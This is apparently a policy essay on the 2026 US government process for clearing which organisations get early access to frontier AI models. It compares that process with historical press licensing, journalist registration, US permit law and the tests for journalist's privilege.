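On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Trump had called for it in section 2 of the order, which gives it no role in choosing who uses AI models. Gold Eagle depends on a temporary law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that without this law "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The law was due to expire at the end of September, and in August the Senate voted to extend it to 11 December.

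Within days of the launch, CNBC reported that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the story relied on two people familiar with the matter, and one of them said Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of these approvals. Quartz (2026) described the same report more cautiously, writing that the administration was "moving to take control" of these decisions.

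CNBC reported that the government was approving users. A White House official replied to CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases". That reply doesn't quite address the claim, which was about users rather than releases.

The strongest evidence on this point comes from the government, through a lawsuit by Protect Democracy. The group requested records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the White House, refused to release any records but supplied an index describing them. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that 28 of the 30 records are messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners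 that the government had cleared for access to a covered model before its release. The government says it is withholding the messages because the names derive from confidential customer lists that the office received for national security purposes.

If this description is accurate, a developer submits a list of customers, officials decide which ones to clear, and the developer learns the result. Most people would call that approval, so CNBC's sources seem to have been right on the main point. They may have been wrong about Gold Eagle, because the index's description of the correspondence includes no terms for joining the clearinghouse.

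The messages run from 25 June to 17 September. The first came the day before the approval of Mythos 5 and the GPT-5.6 preview. Officials finished the rules that the order had called for more than five weeks after that first message, so the government was clearing users before it had a framework for doing so.

The index also suggests that candidates start out as a developer's customers. Officials can presumably remove names, but it isn't clear whether they can add any. If they can't, they could more easily exclude a critic than bring in a friend the developer hadn't proposed.

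### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. An anonymous official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would broadcast them to everyone. The government's index lists the framework as a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.

Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that three of the largest developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed a draft of the framework in late July and sent back edits, though a White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August officials went over the framework with industry at the White House. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended that day's meeting. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.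 Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework was discussed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out. These accounts are consistent if a few smaller companies attended some of the day's meetings and most were not invited.

Reporters have described some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. While the government reviews a model, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own, have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration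 carry out the review and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. There isn't much point in choosing the users of a model that anyone can copy. But the exemption means the government is choosing the users of American closed models, while an open model with equally dangerous skills could come out with no list of approved users.

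These details would not help a bank that wanted to become a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but there were no published criteria and no single office was in charge of the review. The names of successful applicants were also secret, so a company couldn't infer the criteria from them. By contrast, a firm applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can find out in an afternoon whether it has the right accreditation.

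Protect Democracy tried to get the criteria through its lawsuit. In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, Gold Eagle's terms of participation and the legal authority for the two programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused in October despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government cited national security, the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with what an official had implied in August, that the framework was unclassified. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

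By then the administration's public attention had moved on to safety commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment in September focused on independent audits and internal controls. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for the four main goals of their nonbinding accord. One requires developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors may make the developers more careful, but hiring them doesn't establish how to qualify as a trusted partner.

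### The government's case

The NSA knows things about foreign hackers that Anthropic and OpenAI do not, including which targets interest the hackers and which methods they already have. It can therefore judge whether a new model would change much and which defenders need it first. The government also has a good reason to keep the tests classified, since a published threshold would show adversaries which abilities worry the US most.

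The second part of the case is infrastructure. A flaw in a local water system harms people who have never heard of the AI developer involved. Companies choosing their own partners will tend to think of their large customers, whereas a government can give a small utility priority. The order suggests that Trump's officials had this in mind, but the process they built seems poorly suited to it, because a small utility is unlikely to be on a developer's customer list or to have an account representative at OpenAI.

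The administration also stresses that participation is voluntary, and the developers helped shape the system. Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach in the June order. After its models became available again, it offered officials more early access and staff to help with testing. But a developer deciding whether to decline now has to consider what happened on 12 June. Even if a developer agrees freely, the customers who may lose access haven't agreed to anything.

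Secrecy is the weakest part of the case, at least for the criteria. A list of organisations with access to Mythos would help someone planning to steal that access. But Anthropic named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others when it launched Glasswing, so the danger of naming them can't be overwhelming for every partner. A general rule such as "operators of water systems serving more than 50,000 people" would reveal even less. Protect Democracy asked for the partners' names but said it did not want the classified tests or the threshold.

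### Objections from left and right

Many critics would accept a government role if the rules were public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for details in August and complained of an "unpredictable approach". In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the framework was still unpublished that month.

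Publication would not satisfy everyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to what he calls a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. Nolan quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, as saying that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

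Thierer and the Center for American Progress agree on very little else, but both describe the system as licensing in practice. This seems fair for June and July. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for approval of GPT-5.6, but launching without it would have been a serious risk. It's harder to say how well the description fits today. The messages to developers show that officials were still approving early users in mid-September, but not what would have happened to a developer that ignored them.

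Some smaller developers told Nolan they worry that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and companies working with open models didn't know whether they could submit one for review. Similarly, Protect Democracy says that among users, independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, and that a company can't tell whether its competitors have early access it lacks.

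### How much favouritism is documented?

It is well documented that three of the largest developers edited the rules before most of their competitors had seen them. This gave them a chance to shape the system in their own interest. Whether they did so is unknown, because neither the draft nor their edits are public. A voluntary framework for frontier models needs the consent of the companies that build them, so there is a legitimate reason to consult them early. But consulting them first and then showing the result to hardly anyone else creates a risk of capture.

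Political favouritism in the choice of users is so far only a fear. The Center for American Progress describes officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee, an example it labels hypothetical. Protect Democracy argues more cautiously in its complaint that the public can't tell whether some parties get access through "undue influence, favoritism, or other concerning criteria". Neither group names an organisation that gained or lost access because of its politics. The lack of named cases is only mildly reassuring, because the list of users and the criteria are both secret and an excluded company would struggle to find out why it had failed.

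The critics base their fears largely on how the administration has treated companies in other settings. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) says the administration has used regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies. The retaliation claim refers to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

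That dispute began early in 2026, when talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use Claude in classified settings. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By the end of April, however, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, because the agencies wanted Anthropic's newest models.

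Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a federal district judge found its actions against Anthropic, including the designation, "illegal and baseless", as reported in FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The judge considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

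There is little evidence that the June directive was another round of the same fight. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI, which had no quarrel of this kind with the Pentagon, to hold back its new models too. But OpenAI got a request and time to arrange a preview, while Anthropic got a legal order and ninety minutes, and its customers lost access. The bypass report or bad relations might explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell which.

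The concern about the trusted partner list applies even if officials have no grudge against any particular hospital or bank. Users get access through a developer, and one court has already found that the government punished a developer for what it said. If officials fall out with that developer again, they could delay clearing its customers without giving them a reason.

### Foreign users and allies

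Foreigners lost the most access in June and waited the longest afterwards. The directive covered every foreign national, whether a hospital engineer in Canada or a researcher at Anthropic. The 26 June approval covered only US organisations. Anthropic had already selected Glasswing's international partners for its less restricted models, but they were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

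Nationality is a crude way to judge how dangerous someone is. Governments have long used it in export controls, and it is easier to check than intent, but using it means treating a British security researcher like a Russian one. Anthropic's later verification scheme is better in this respect because foreign applicants can at least offer evidence of something other than citizenship.

Allied governments don't seem to know where they stand either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* found it unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond. An ally that gets a new model late has less time to repair its systems before attackers get something similar. This can hurt the United States too, since American companies use much of the same software and networks.

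Foreign users who can't get access have alternatives. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, called this "concerning" and warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". A foreign security team that can't get an answer from Washington can switch to a Chinese model, and the US government will have no influence over how the team uses it.

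## What happened where governments licensed the press?

For much of the seventeenth century, printers in England legally needed official approval to print a book, and the government relied on leading members of the book trade to enforce the rule. Critics who call the trusted partner system "licensing" are comparing it with arrangements like this. More recent governments have often licensed journalists rather than texts, which is closer to what AI developers do when they vet users.

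### How England licensed books

Parliament passed *An Ordinance for the Regulating of Printing* (British History Online) on 14 June 1643, during the Civil War. It required printers to get a licenser's approval for any book or pamphlet and to enter the work in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers.

Parliament divided licensing by subject, according to British History Online's *A Particular of the Names of the Licensers*. Twelve men reviewed works on theology, judges and senior lawyers reviewed those on law, and the heads of the physicians' college reviewed those on medicine. The Stationers' own clerk approved small pamphlets. John Booker, one of the licensers for almanacs, was an astrologer who wrote almanacs himself. William Lilly, a rival astrologer, later complained that Booker had mangled Lilly's first almanac before approving it.

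The Company also did much of the policing. Its master and wardens, alongside officers of Parliament, could search wherever they chose, destroy illegal presses and arrest authors and printers, breaking down doors if anyone resisted. The order required them to look for seditious pamphlets and, in the same searches, for unauthorised copies of books that belonged to the Company or its members. This arrangement gave the Company legal power to raid its competitors while providing Parliament with enforcers who knew the printing trade.

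Charles II wanted similar controls after the monarchy returned in 1660. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, quotes a minister telling the Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the rebellion. Under the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, publishing a book legally involved four things:

1. The printer needed a place in the trade. The Act aimed to cut the number of master printers to twenty, besides those of the king and the universities, and the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London filled any vacancies. Each new printer pledged £300 not to print unlicensed books.
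2. A licenser had to approve the text. Senior judges were responsible for law books, the secretaries of state for history and politics, and the archbishop or bishop for almost everything else.
3. The licenser could keep a copy to catch later changes, and signed a statement that the book contained nothing against the Christian faith, the Church or the government. The printer put this statement at the front.
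4. The printer entered the book in the Company's register, which also recorded who had the right to print it.

The Act even required a carpenter who built a press, or a smith who forged its ironwork, to tell the Company first. A printer who broke the rules lost the right to work for three years, or for life after a second offence.

The Act exempted one man, a stationer called John Streater, from all these rules. He could carry on printing "as if this Act had never beene made", and the Act gave no reason for this. Although the clause required no credentials, it is probably the closest thing in this history to a credentialed exemption.

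The Company was an unreliable enforcer. Roger L'Estrange, who ran press control for the government from 1663 to 1688, distrusted the Stationers. According to a historian cited by Deazley, he thought the printers and booksellers who were supposed to uphold the system were undermining it. The 1662 Act had already given some of the searching to the king's messengers but left the Company's commercial rights in place, so the Stationers kept their benefits while doing less of the work.

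### Milton's objections

The poet John Milton attacked the 1643 order the following year in *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet addressed to Parliament. Much of it is about religion and virtue, but Milton also made several practical arguments against licensing.

He argued that the order was failing at its main task, because a royalist newspaper attacking Parliament still came out every week. To make the order effective, Parliament would have to review every book already in circulation, hold all foreign books at the port until someone had read them, and hire many more officials. Even then, ideas would spread by word of mouth.

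Milton also thought the licensers would be bad at their job. A person learned enough to judge other people's books would hate spending every day reading manuscripts chosen by someone else, so the post would go to people who were ignorant, careless or motivated by money. The argument still holds, since few excellent penetration testers want to spend their careers reading other testers' paperwork.

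Milton argued that licensing would hurt good authors most. An author who had a new idea while the book was at the press had to find the same licenser again and get the change approved, perhaps a dozen times for one book. Licensers would also tend to approve only what most people already believed, because approving something unusual was risky for them. Milton found the procedure insulting because it treated people who had never done anything wrong as suspects.

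Milton suspected that commercial interests were behind the order. He blamed "old patentees and monopolizers in the trade of bookselling" for using the protection of poor members and of legitimate copyrights as a pretext to gain power over their neighbours. The order's text makes this easy to believe, though Milton didn't prove it.

Milton wanted some regulation of the press. He supported an earlier order that required the printer's name, and preferably the author's, on every book, and he wanted the authorities to destroy harmful books after publication. He opposed toleration for Catholics, whom he considered a threat to all other religions and to the state. In 1651 he became a licenser for a government newspaper. His exception for Catholics weakens his case against licensing, because a licenser could use the same reasoning against any group that seemed threatening.

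In the pamphlet, Milton called a law frivolous if it restrained things "uncertainly and yet equally working to good and to evil", which comes close to describing dual-use technology. His standard would rule out most controls on such technology, and it seems too strong. A restriction can be worthwhile if the bad uses do much more harm than the good uses do good, or if officials can tell good users from bad ones.

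### Why the Commons let the law die

The 1662 Act was due to last two years, but Parliament kept renewing it until 1679, when it lapsed. Parliament revived it in 1685, and it stayed in force until 1695. By then its most effective opponent was the philosopher John Locke, whose complaints were much more practical than Milton's.

In 1693 Locke wrote about the Act to his close friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, and asked him to consider book buyers as well as booksellers. According to Deazley, Locke mentioned the liberty to print in a longer commentary in 1694 but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". The Company had a monopoly on the Latin classics, and Locke thought its editions were badly printed, full of mistakes and far too expensive. He suggested limiting the right to print a book to perhaps 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first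 printing.

Members of the trade also complained. The pamphlet *Reasons humbly offered to be considered before the Act for Printing* argued that the Company's leaders had used the Act to raise book prices and had impoverished most of the Company's own members. Another pamphlet, *Reasons for Reviving and Continuing the Act for the Regulation of Printing*, replied that some form of licensing had existed for almost a century and that illegal pamphlets had kept appearing despite every order until Parliament made the rules law.

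On 17 April 1695 the Commons approved eighteen reasons for refusing to renew the Act, which appear in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. Clarke presented them. Few mention freedom of speech, and many describe ordinary administrative failures:

- The Act banned "offensive" books without defining the word. If the Catholic King James II had stayed on the throne, members noted, officials would have found books against Catholicism offensive.
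- Licensers could charge what they liked, and some had used this to extort money.
- The officials who inspected imported books had no deadline, so an importer could go bankrupt while the stock rotted at the customs house.
- The Company controlled the register, so it could block harmless books or enter other people's work as its own.
- The penalties were excessive, and judges could choose almost any punishment short of death or mutilation.
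- John Streater could print whatever he pleased, and the Commons saw "no Cause to distinguish him from the rest of the Subjects of England".

The House of Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May. The press grew quickly afterwards, and a student thesis by Kazan cites newspaper sales of 44,000 copies a week in that period. But the government could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel.

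### Costa Rica's licence for journalists

A government can also license writers rather than texts. Costa Rica did this in 1969 with a law that reserved reporting for members of the Colegio de Periodistas, an association of journalists that generally admitted only journalism graduates. In 1983 a court sentenced Stephen Schmidt, who wrote for an English-language weekly and had a journalism degree, to three months in prison for practising without membership.

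The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found no violation in Schmidt's case. At the request of a newspaper publishers' group, Costa Rica then asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights whether such laws were compatible with the American Convention on Human Rights. The court answered in *Advisory Opinion OC-5/85* (1985). At least ten other countries in the region had similar laws at the time, so the question mattered well beyond Costa Rica.

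The law's defenders had a reasonable case. Every profession in Costa Rica had to organise itself into a public body of this kind, and the defenders saw no reason to exempt journalists. Membership let the profession enforce ethical standards and ensured that reporters were properly trained. The association also claimed to protect reporters from media owners, who would otherwise completely control hiring and what the public heard.

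The Inter-American Court accepted that professional associations are a legitimate way to keep members honest, but it did not accept that a country could require reporters to join one. The Convention protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information. In the Court's view, a professional journalist is someone who exercises this freedom regularly and for pay. No single right in the Convention covers the practice of medicine or law in the same way, so a state can stop an unqualified person from performing surgery without taking away a freedom that the Convention gives to everyone.

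The judges also reasoned that barring non-members from reporting deprives readers of whatever those people would have found out, which works against the goal of keeping the public well informed. A country could protect journalists' independence from their employers by passing a law that covers anyone who practises journalism, without limiting the occupation to a small group. The Court also thought an enforceable code of ethics could be legitimate.

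Costa Rica's law let anyone write opinion columns, which its defenders offered as proof that ideas could circulate freely. The Court replied that people also have a right to gather and publish facts. However, the judges considered censorship a more extreme violation than compulsory membership. The decision was unanimous, six votes to none (Zagaris, 1986, *Inter-American Court Declares Licensing of Journalists Illegal*). Costa Rica's constitutional court struck down the membership requirement ten years later.

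### Ethiopia and Italy

Ethiopia shows how a government can use registration against its critics without banning any particular article. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports in *Ethiopia revokes Addis Standard’s license amid escalating crackdown on independent media* (2026) that the country's media authority cancelled the online registration of Addis Standard, an independent news outlet, on 24 February 2026. CPJ called this retaliation and said the regulator had relied on vague rules about "national interest" and "media ethics". Earlier that month, Ethiopia had withdrawn the accreditation of Reuters journalists after an investigative report, according to CPJ's *Press Accreditation* page. CPJ campaigns on behalf of journalists, and the regulator would presumably describe its motives differently. But a rule against harming the national interest is vague enough to cover almost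 any damaging story, much like the ban on "offensive" books.

Cambodia's good-character requirements create a similar opening. International IDEA's *Ministry tightens press registration and regulations* (2025) reports that journalists seeking accreditation for 2026 need a letter of good conduct from local authorities and must not be facing any legal action or formal complaint. A reporter who has exposed a corrupt local official may therefore need a letter from that official's colleagues, and anyone who dislikes a story can endanger the reporter's accreditation by filing a formal complaint.

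Italy, a democracy, also requires journalists to register, but the profession runs the register. The Fascist government introduced compulsory registration in the 1920s and used it to exclude opponents. A 1963 law created the current Order of Journalists, whose members elect most of its governing bodies. Full-time professionals traditionally qualify through eighteen months of training and a state exam. People who combine journalism with other work can join a separate list after two years of regular paid writing. The Order can reprimand, suspend or expel members who break its rules.

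Italy's Constitutional Court upheld this system in 1968, partly because collective organisation helps journalists resist pressure from their employers. The same argument failed in the Inter-American Court in 1985. The Italian judges also stressed that people outside the Order could still publish their views in newspapers, because the law regulated a profession rather than the expression of ideas.

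The Order is good evidence that compulsory registration doesn't inevitably give the government control of the press. But Italy also has independent courts, opposition parties and competing newspapers, so the Order's design may be only part of the reason. Self-government also doesn't protect people the profession wants to keep out. In a 1997 referendum, about two-thirds of those who voted wanted to abolish the Order, but turnout was around 30%, too low for the result to count.

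### American limits on permits

The US Supreme Court has spent decades working out how much discretion officials can have over permits for expression, starting with a case very close to the English one. The city of Griffin, Georgia, banned the distribution of any literature without the city manager's written permission, and convicted Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, of handing out religious tracts. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Court struck down the rule, referring to Milton and the struggle against licensers. Lovell had never applied for permission, but the Court said she didn't need to because the rule was invalid from the start.

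In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The censors admitted that they would have approved the film, but the Court overturned the conviction because the procedure was unfair. It ruled that states could review films in advance only if the censor had to prove that a film was unprotected by the Constitution, and had to either approve it or go to court within a short fixed period. A judge then had to make a final decision promptly.

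The city of Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide who could put newspaper vending boxes on public pavements. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but the city had set no real limits on what those reasons could be. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the US Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a newspaper could challenge this power without first applying and being turned down. A publisher that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its coverage, and nobody will see the articles it didn't print. Without standards, favouritism is also hard to prove, since the mayor can invent a respectable reason afterwards.

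The Lakewood majority allowed this kind of challenge only when a permit rule is closely connected to expression. Requiring a newspaper to get a building permit for its printing plant, for example, isn't a form of censorship. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that public park permits don't need all of Freedman's procedures if officials ignore what the speakers want to say, although they still need adequate standards.

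### How far the comparison goes

Everyone has a right to publish, but nobody has an established right to make a particular company's model write exploits. By the Inter-American Court's reasoning, a penetration tester is more like a doctor than a journalist, and a government could require some proof of competence before allowing dangerous work.

The harm is also different. A seditious pamphlet does its damage by persuading readers, who can ignore it or read a reply, while a working exploit can take over a hospital's computers whatever anyone there believes. Milton's hope that truth will defeat falsehood in an open contest therefore doesn't help, and his preference for punishment afterwards doesn't help either if the attacker is abroad and impossible to identify. The strongest conclusion from the history of the press, that prior approval is wrong in itself, doesn't apply to the most dangerous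 AI capabilities.

But the case for treating access like a right is much stronger when the user wants an explanation than when the user wants a working attack. The AppSec Santa analyst, who wanted a worm explained, was doing something very close to journalism, unlike someone asking a model to break into a power station's control system. This difference supports making the lowest tier easy to enter. Checking names and keeping records at that level resembles the rule Milton was willing to accept, while using discretion to judge each applicant's worth is closer to the system he opposed.

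The American cases give rejected applicants little direct help. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't stop Anthropic or OpenAI from keeping "sole discretion" over access. An excluded company would have a stronger case against the government officials who clear names for the trusted partner list, but it would still have to convince a judge that access to a model is closely connected to expression. The judge might think that approval for access is more like a building permit.

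The cases are more useful here as advice about how to run a scheme than as law. The Commons complained in 1695 about undefined terms and missing deadlines, which are problems any licensing scheme can have. Anthropic's tiers do fairly well by this measure, but the trusted partner process, with its secret criteria, has the fault that the Supreme Court found in Lakewood. Self-censorship could also be a problem, since a security firm that depends on access to Mythos may hesitate to criticise Anthropic or the officials who approve its users.

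Freedman's rule that the censor bears the burden of proof would be a mistake here. If a developer had to prove in court that each rejected applicant was dangerous, fraudsters would get access easily, because they control most of the evidence about who they are. For the offensive tiers, it makes sense for the applicant to provide the proof, though the developer can still give reasons and decide promptly.

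The Stationers show the danger of letting established firms control who enters their market. The accrediting bodies that Anthropic relies on can't raid competitors, but one run by large testing firms could still disadvantage small ones. The Cambodian problem can also arise, because many software companies issue the CVE entries for their own products. A researcher's proof of competence may therefore depend on a company that the research has embarrassed.

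Milton's argument that licensing is ineffective is only partly convincing for AI. Illegal presses kept printing, and attackers can already download capable open models. But delay is more useful in cybersecurity than in politics, because defenders can use the time for repairs. Once freely available models can do the same work, the restriction protects very little and the exemption becomes mainly a privilege. In England the privilege ended because the Act expired periodically unless its supporters won a vote to renew it, and they lost that vote in 1695.

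## How does the law decide who may claim a journalist's privilege?

A journalist's privilege is a limited right to refuse to reveal sources or unpublished material when a court or an investigator demands them. Like a credentialed exemption, it excuses some people from a rule that binds everyone else, here the duty to give evidence, so someone has to decide who qualifies. Journalists claim the privilege when they receive a demand, and a judge then decides whether they qualify, whereas in Costa Rica they had to apply for membership in advance.

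### Why the Supreme Court avoided defining a journalist

In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment gives reporters no right to refuse relevant questions in a grand jury investigation conducted in good faith. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that investigates crimes and decides whether to bring charges. The decision combined the cases of three reporters who had resisted grand juries. Paul Branzburg had watched people in Kentucky turn marijuana into hashish and refused to name them. Earl Caldwell of the New York Times had won the trust of the Black Panther Party and argued that merely appearing before a secret grand jury would destroy that trust.

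The majority doubted that subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) did much damage to reporting. It cited a survey of 975 reporters. Slightly more than half relied on regular confidential sources for at least a tenth of their stories, and only 8% of that group could say with some certainty that the threat of subpoenas had harmed their work.

The majority also worried that judges would eventually have to define which reporters could claim the privilege. It called this "a questionable procedure" because press freedom belongs to "the lonely pamphleteer" as much as to a large publisher. Lecturers, pollsters, novelists, academics and dramatists also inform the public and could say that they rely on confidential sources. Criminals might set up a sham newspaper to shield themselves from a grand jury, and judges could hardly expose it without examining what it printed.

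This is a serious objection, but it counts against a constitutional rule written by judges more than against the privilege itself. The majority said Congress and the states could create a privilege as narrow or broad as they liked, and a legislature can correct a bad definition much more easily than the Supreme Court can.

Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, would have made the government show three things before a reporter had to reveal confidences to a grand jury:

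1. There is probable cause to believe that the reporter has information clearly relevant to a specific probable crime.
2. The government can't get the information in another way that does less damage to First Amendment rights.
3. The government has a compelling and overriding interest in the information.

The reporter would first have to ask a judge to cancel the subpoena and explain why the relationship was confidential. The burden would then fall on the government.

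Stewart's test depends mostly on the government's demand for evidence rather than on who is resisting it, so defining who counts as a journalist is less pressing. If the government can overcome the privilege whenever it really needs the evidence, wrongly including a few people does limited harm. The majority replied that a conditional privilege wouldn't reassure sources, since neither they nor the reporter could predict what a judge would later decide.

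Justice Lewis Powell supplied the fifth vote in Branzburg v. Hayes (1972) but wrote separately that judges should weigh press freedom against the duty to testify in each case. Many lower courts have relied on his opinion to recognise a qualified privilege, especially in civil cases. They have therefore had to decide who may claim it, a question the majority wanted to avoid.

### Status and function

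Maryland passed the first state shield law, which protects reporters' sources, in 1896, and most states now have one. Some shield laws depend heavily on a status test, which grants a right because of who someone is, such as an employee of a newspaper. New York's law covers "professional journalists and newscasters", and in 1979 a New York court refused to protect the author of a book because he wasn't a professional journalist. A function test grants the right because of what someone is doing, such as gathering news for publication. Three well-known cases show how differently courts can decide who qualifies.

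The first arose from a civil suit against Claus von Bulow, whom a jury had acquitted of trying to murder his wife. Her children sued him on her behalf and demanded documents from his companion, Andrea Reynolds: investigators' reports she had commissioned on the children's lifestyles, her notes on the criminal trial, and the manuscript of a book about the case. Reynolds claimed the privilege, producing a press card from Polish Radio and Television and evidence of a press pass from the New York Post.

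In *Martha Von Bulow v. Claus Von Bulow*, Judge Timbers (1987) wrote for a federal appeals court that credentials alone did not entitle Reynolds to the privilege. Anyone claiming it had to prove that they intended to inform the public when they began gathering the information. A novice could qualify, and so could someone writing a book or a handbill. Reynolds lost because she had ordered the reports at issue to check the children's credibility and for her own "peace of mind", and her lawyer conceded that her main concern had been to vindicate von Bulow. Deciding later to write a book did not protect material she had collected for another reason.

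The second case concerned PowerPage and Apple Insider, two websites that covered Apple products. In November 2004, they published details of an unreleased audio device, some of which closely matched a confidential Apple presentation. Apple sued the unknown leakers and got permission to demand information from the sites and from the company that hosted PowerPage's email. The publishers asked the trial judge to protect them from these demands, but he refused, remarking that PowerPage had contributed "essentially no added value" to Apple's information.

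The California Court of Appeal's *Jason O'Grady et al. v. The Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (2006) reversed that decision. Apple argued that the sites weren't doing legitimate journalism, but the judges could think of "no workable test or principle" for separating legitimate from illegitimate news. California's shield law protects people connected with a "newspaper, magazine, or other periodical publication", and the judges concluded from the law's purpose that it covered sites that gathered news and regularly published it to an interested audience. One of the successful claimants gave evidence under the pseudonym Kasper Jade, and Apple didn't object. A security researcher who used a pseudonym would have a harder time passing Anthropic's identity checks.

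The third case most resembles independent security research. Shellee Hale, a life coach who had once worked for Microsoft, began investigating the online pornography industry after men posing as clients exposed themselves to her on video calls. She looked into a data breach at Too Much Media, a company whose software tracked commissions for pornography sites. The breach may have exposed thousands of customers who thought they had signed up anonymously. Hale suggested on an industry message board that the company had profited from the breach and that its owners had threatened people who questioned them. The company and its owners sued her for defamation. When they sought to question her, she invoked New Jersey's shield law to protect her sources.

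In *Too Much Media, LLC, et al. v. Shellee Hale*, Chief Justice Rabner (2011) wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court that anyone claiming the privilege needed a connection to news media, a purpose of gathering or spreading news, and material obtained through professional newsgathering, so intention alone wasn't enough. News media could include unfamiliar outlets if they were similar to newspapers, magazines or broadcasters. Earlier New Jersey decisions had protected a free tabloid, the author of a nonfiction book and the makers of a reality television show, but not a public relations firm. The court considered the message board where Hale had posted closer to unedited letters to the editor than to news media, and it denied her the privilege.

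The court did reject several professional requirements that a lower court had imposed. Hale didn't need credentials, interview notes or confidentiality agreements with her sources, and she didn't have to identify herself to them as a reporter. A blogger working alone might qualify. Hale had planned her own news site, and she might have had a much stronger case if she had launched it and published the same findings there.

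New Jersey's privilege is absolute in civil defamation cases, so a person who qualifies can keep a source secret however badly the other side needs the name. The legislature therefore had good reason to exclude casual commenters, although the line seems awkward because the value of investigating a breach doesn't depend much on which website carries the results. A stronger privilege needs stricter eligibility rules, and so does a higher tier of AI access.

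Status also matters more in practice than these tests suggest. Rabner expected a short signed statement to be enough for most reporters at established outlets, while "self-appointed journalists" with little track record would probably face a hearing. This is a sensible use of status, because a newspaper job is decent evidence that someone gathers news, and people without one can still qualify by proving their case at the hearing.

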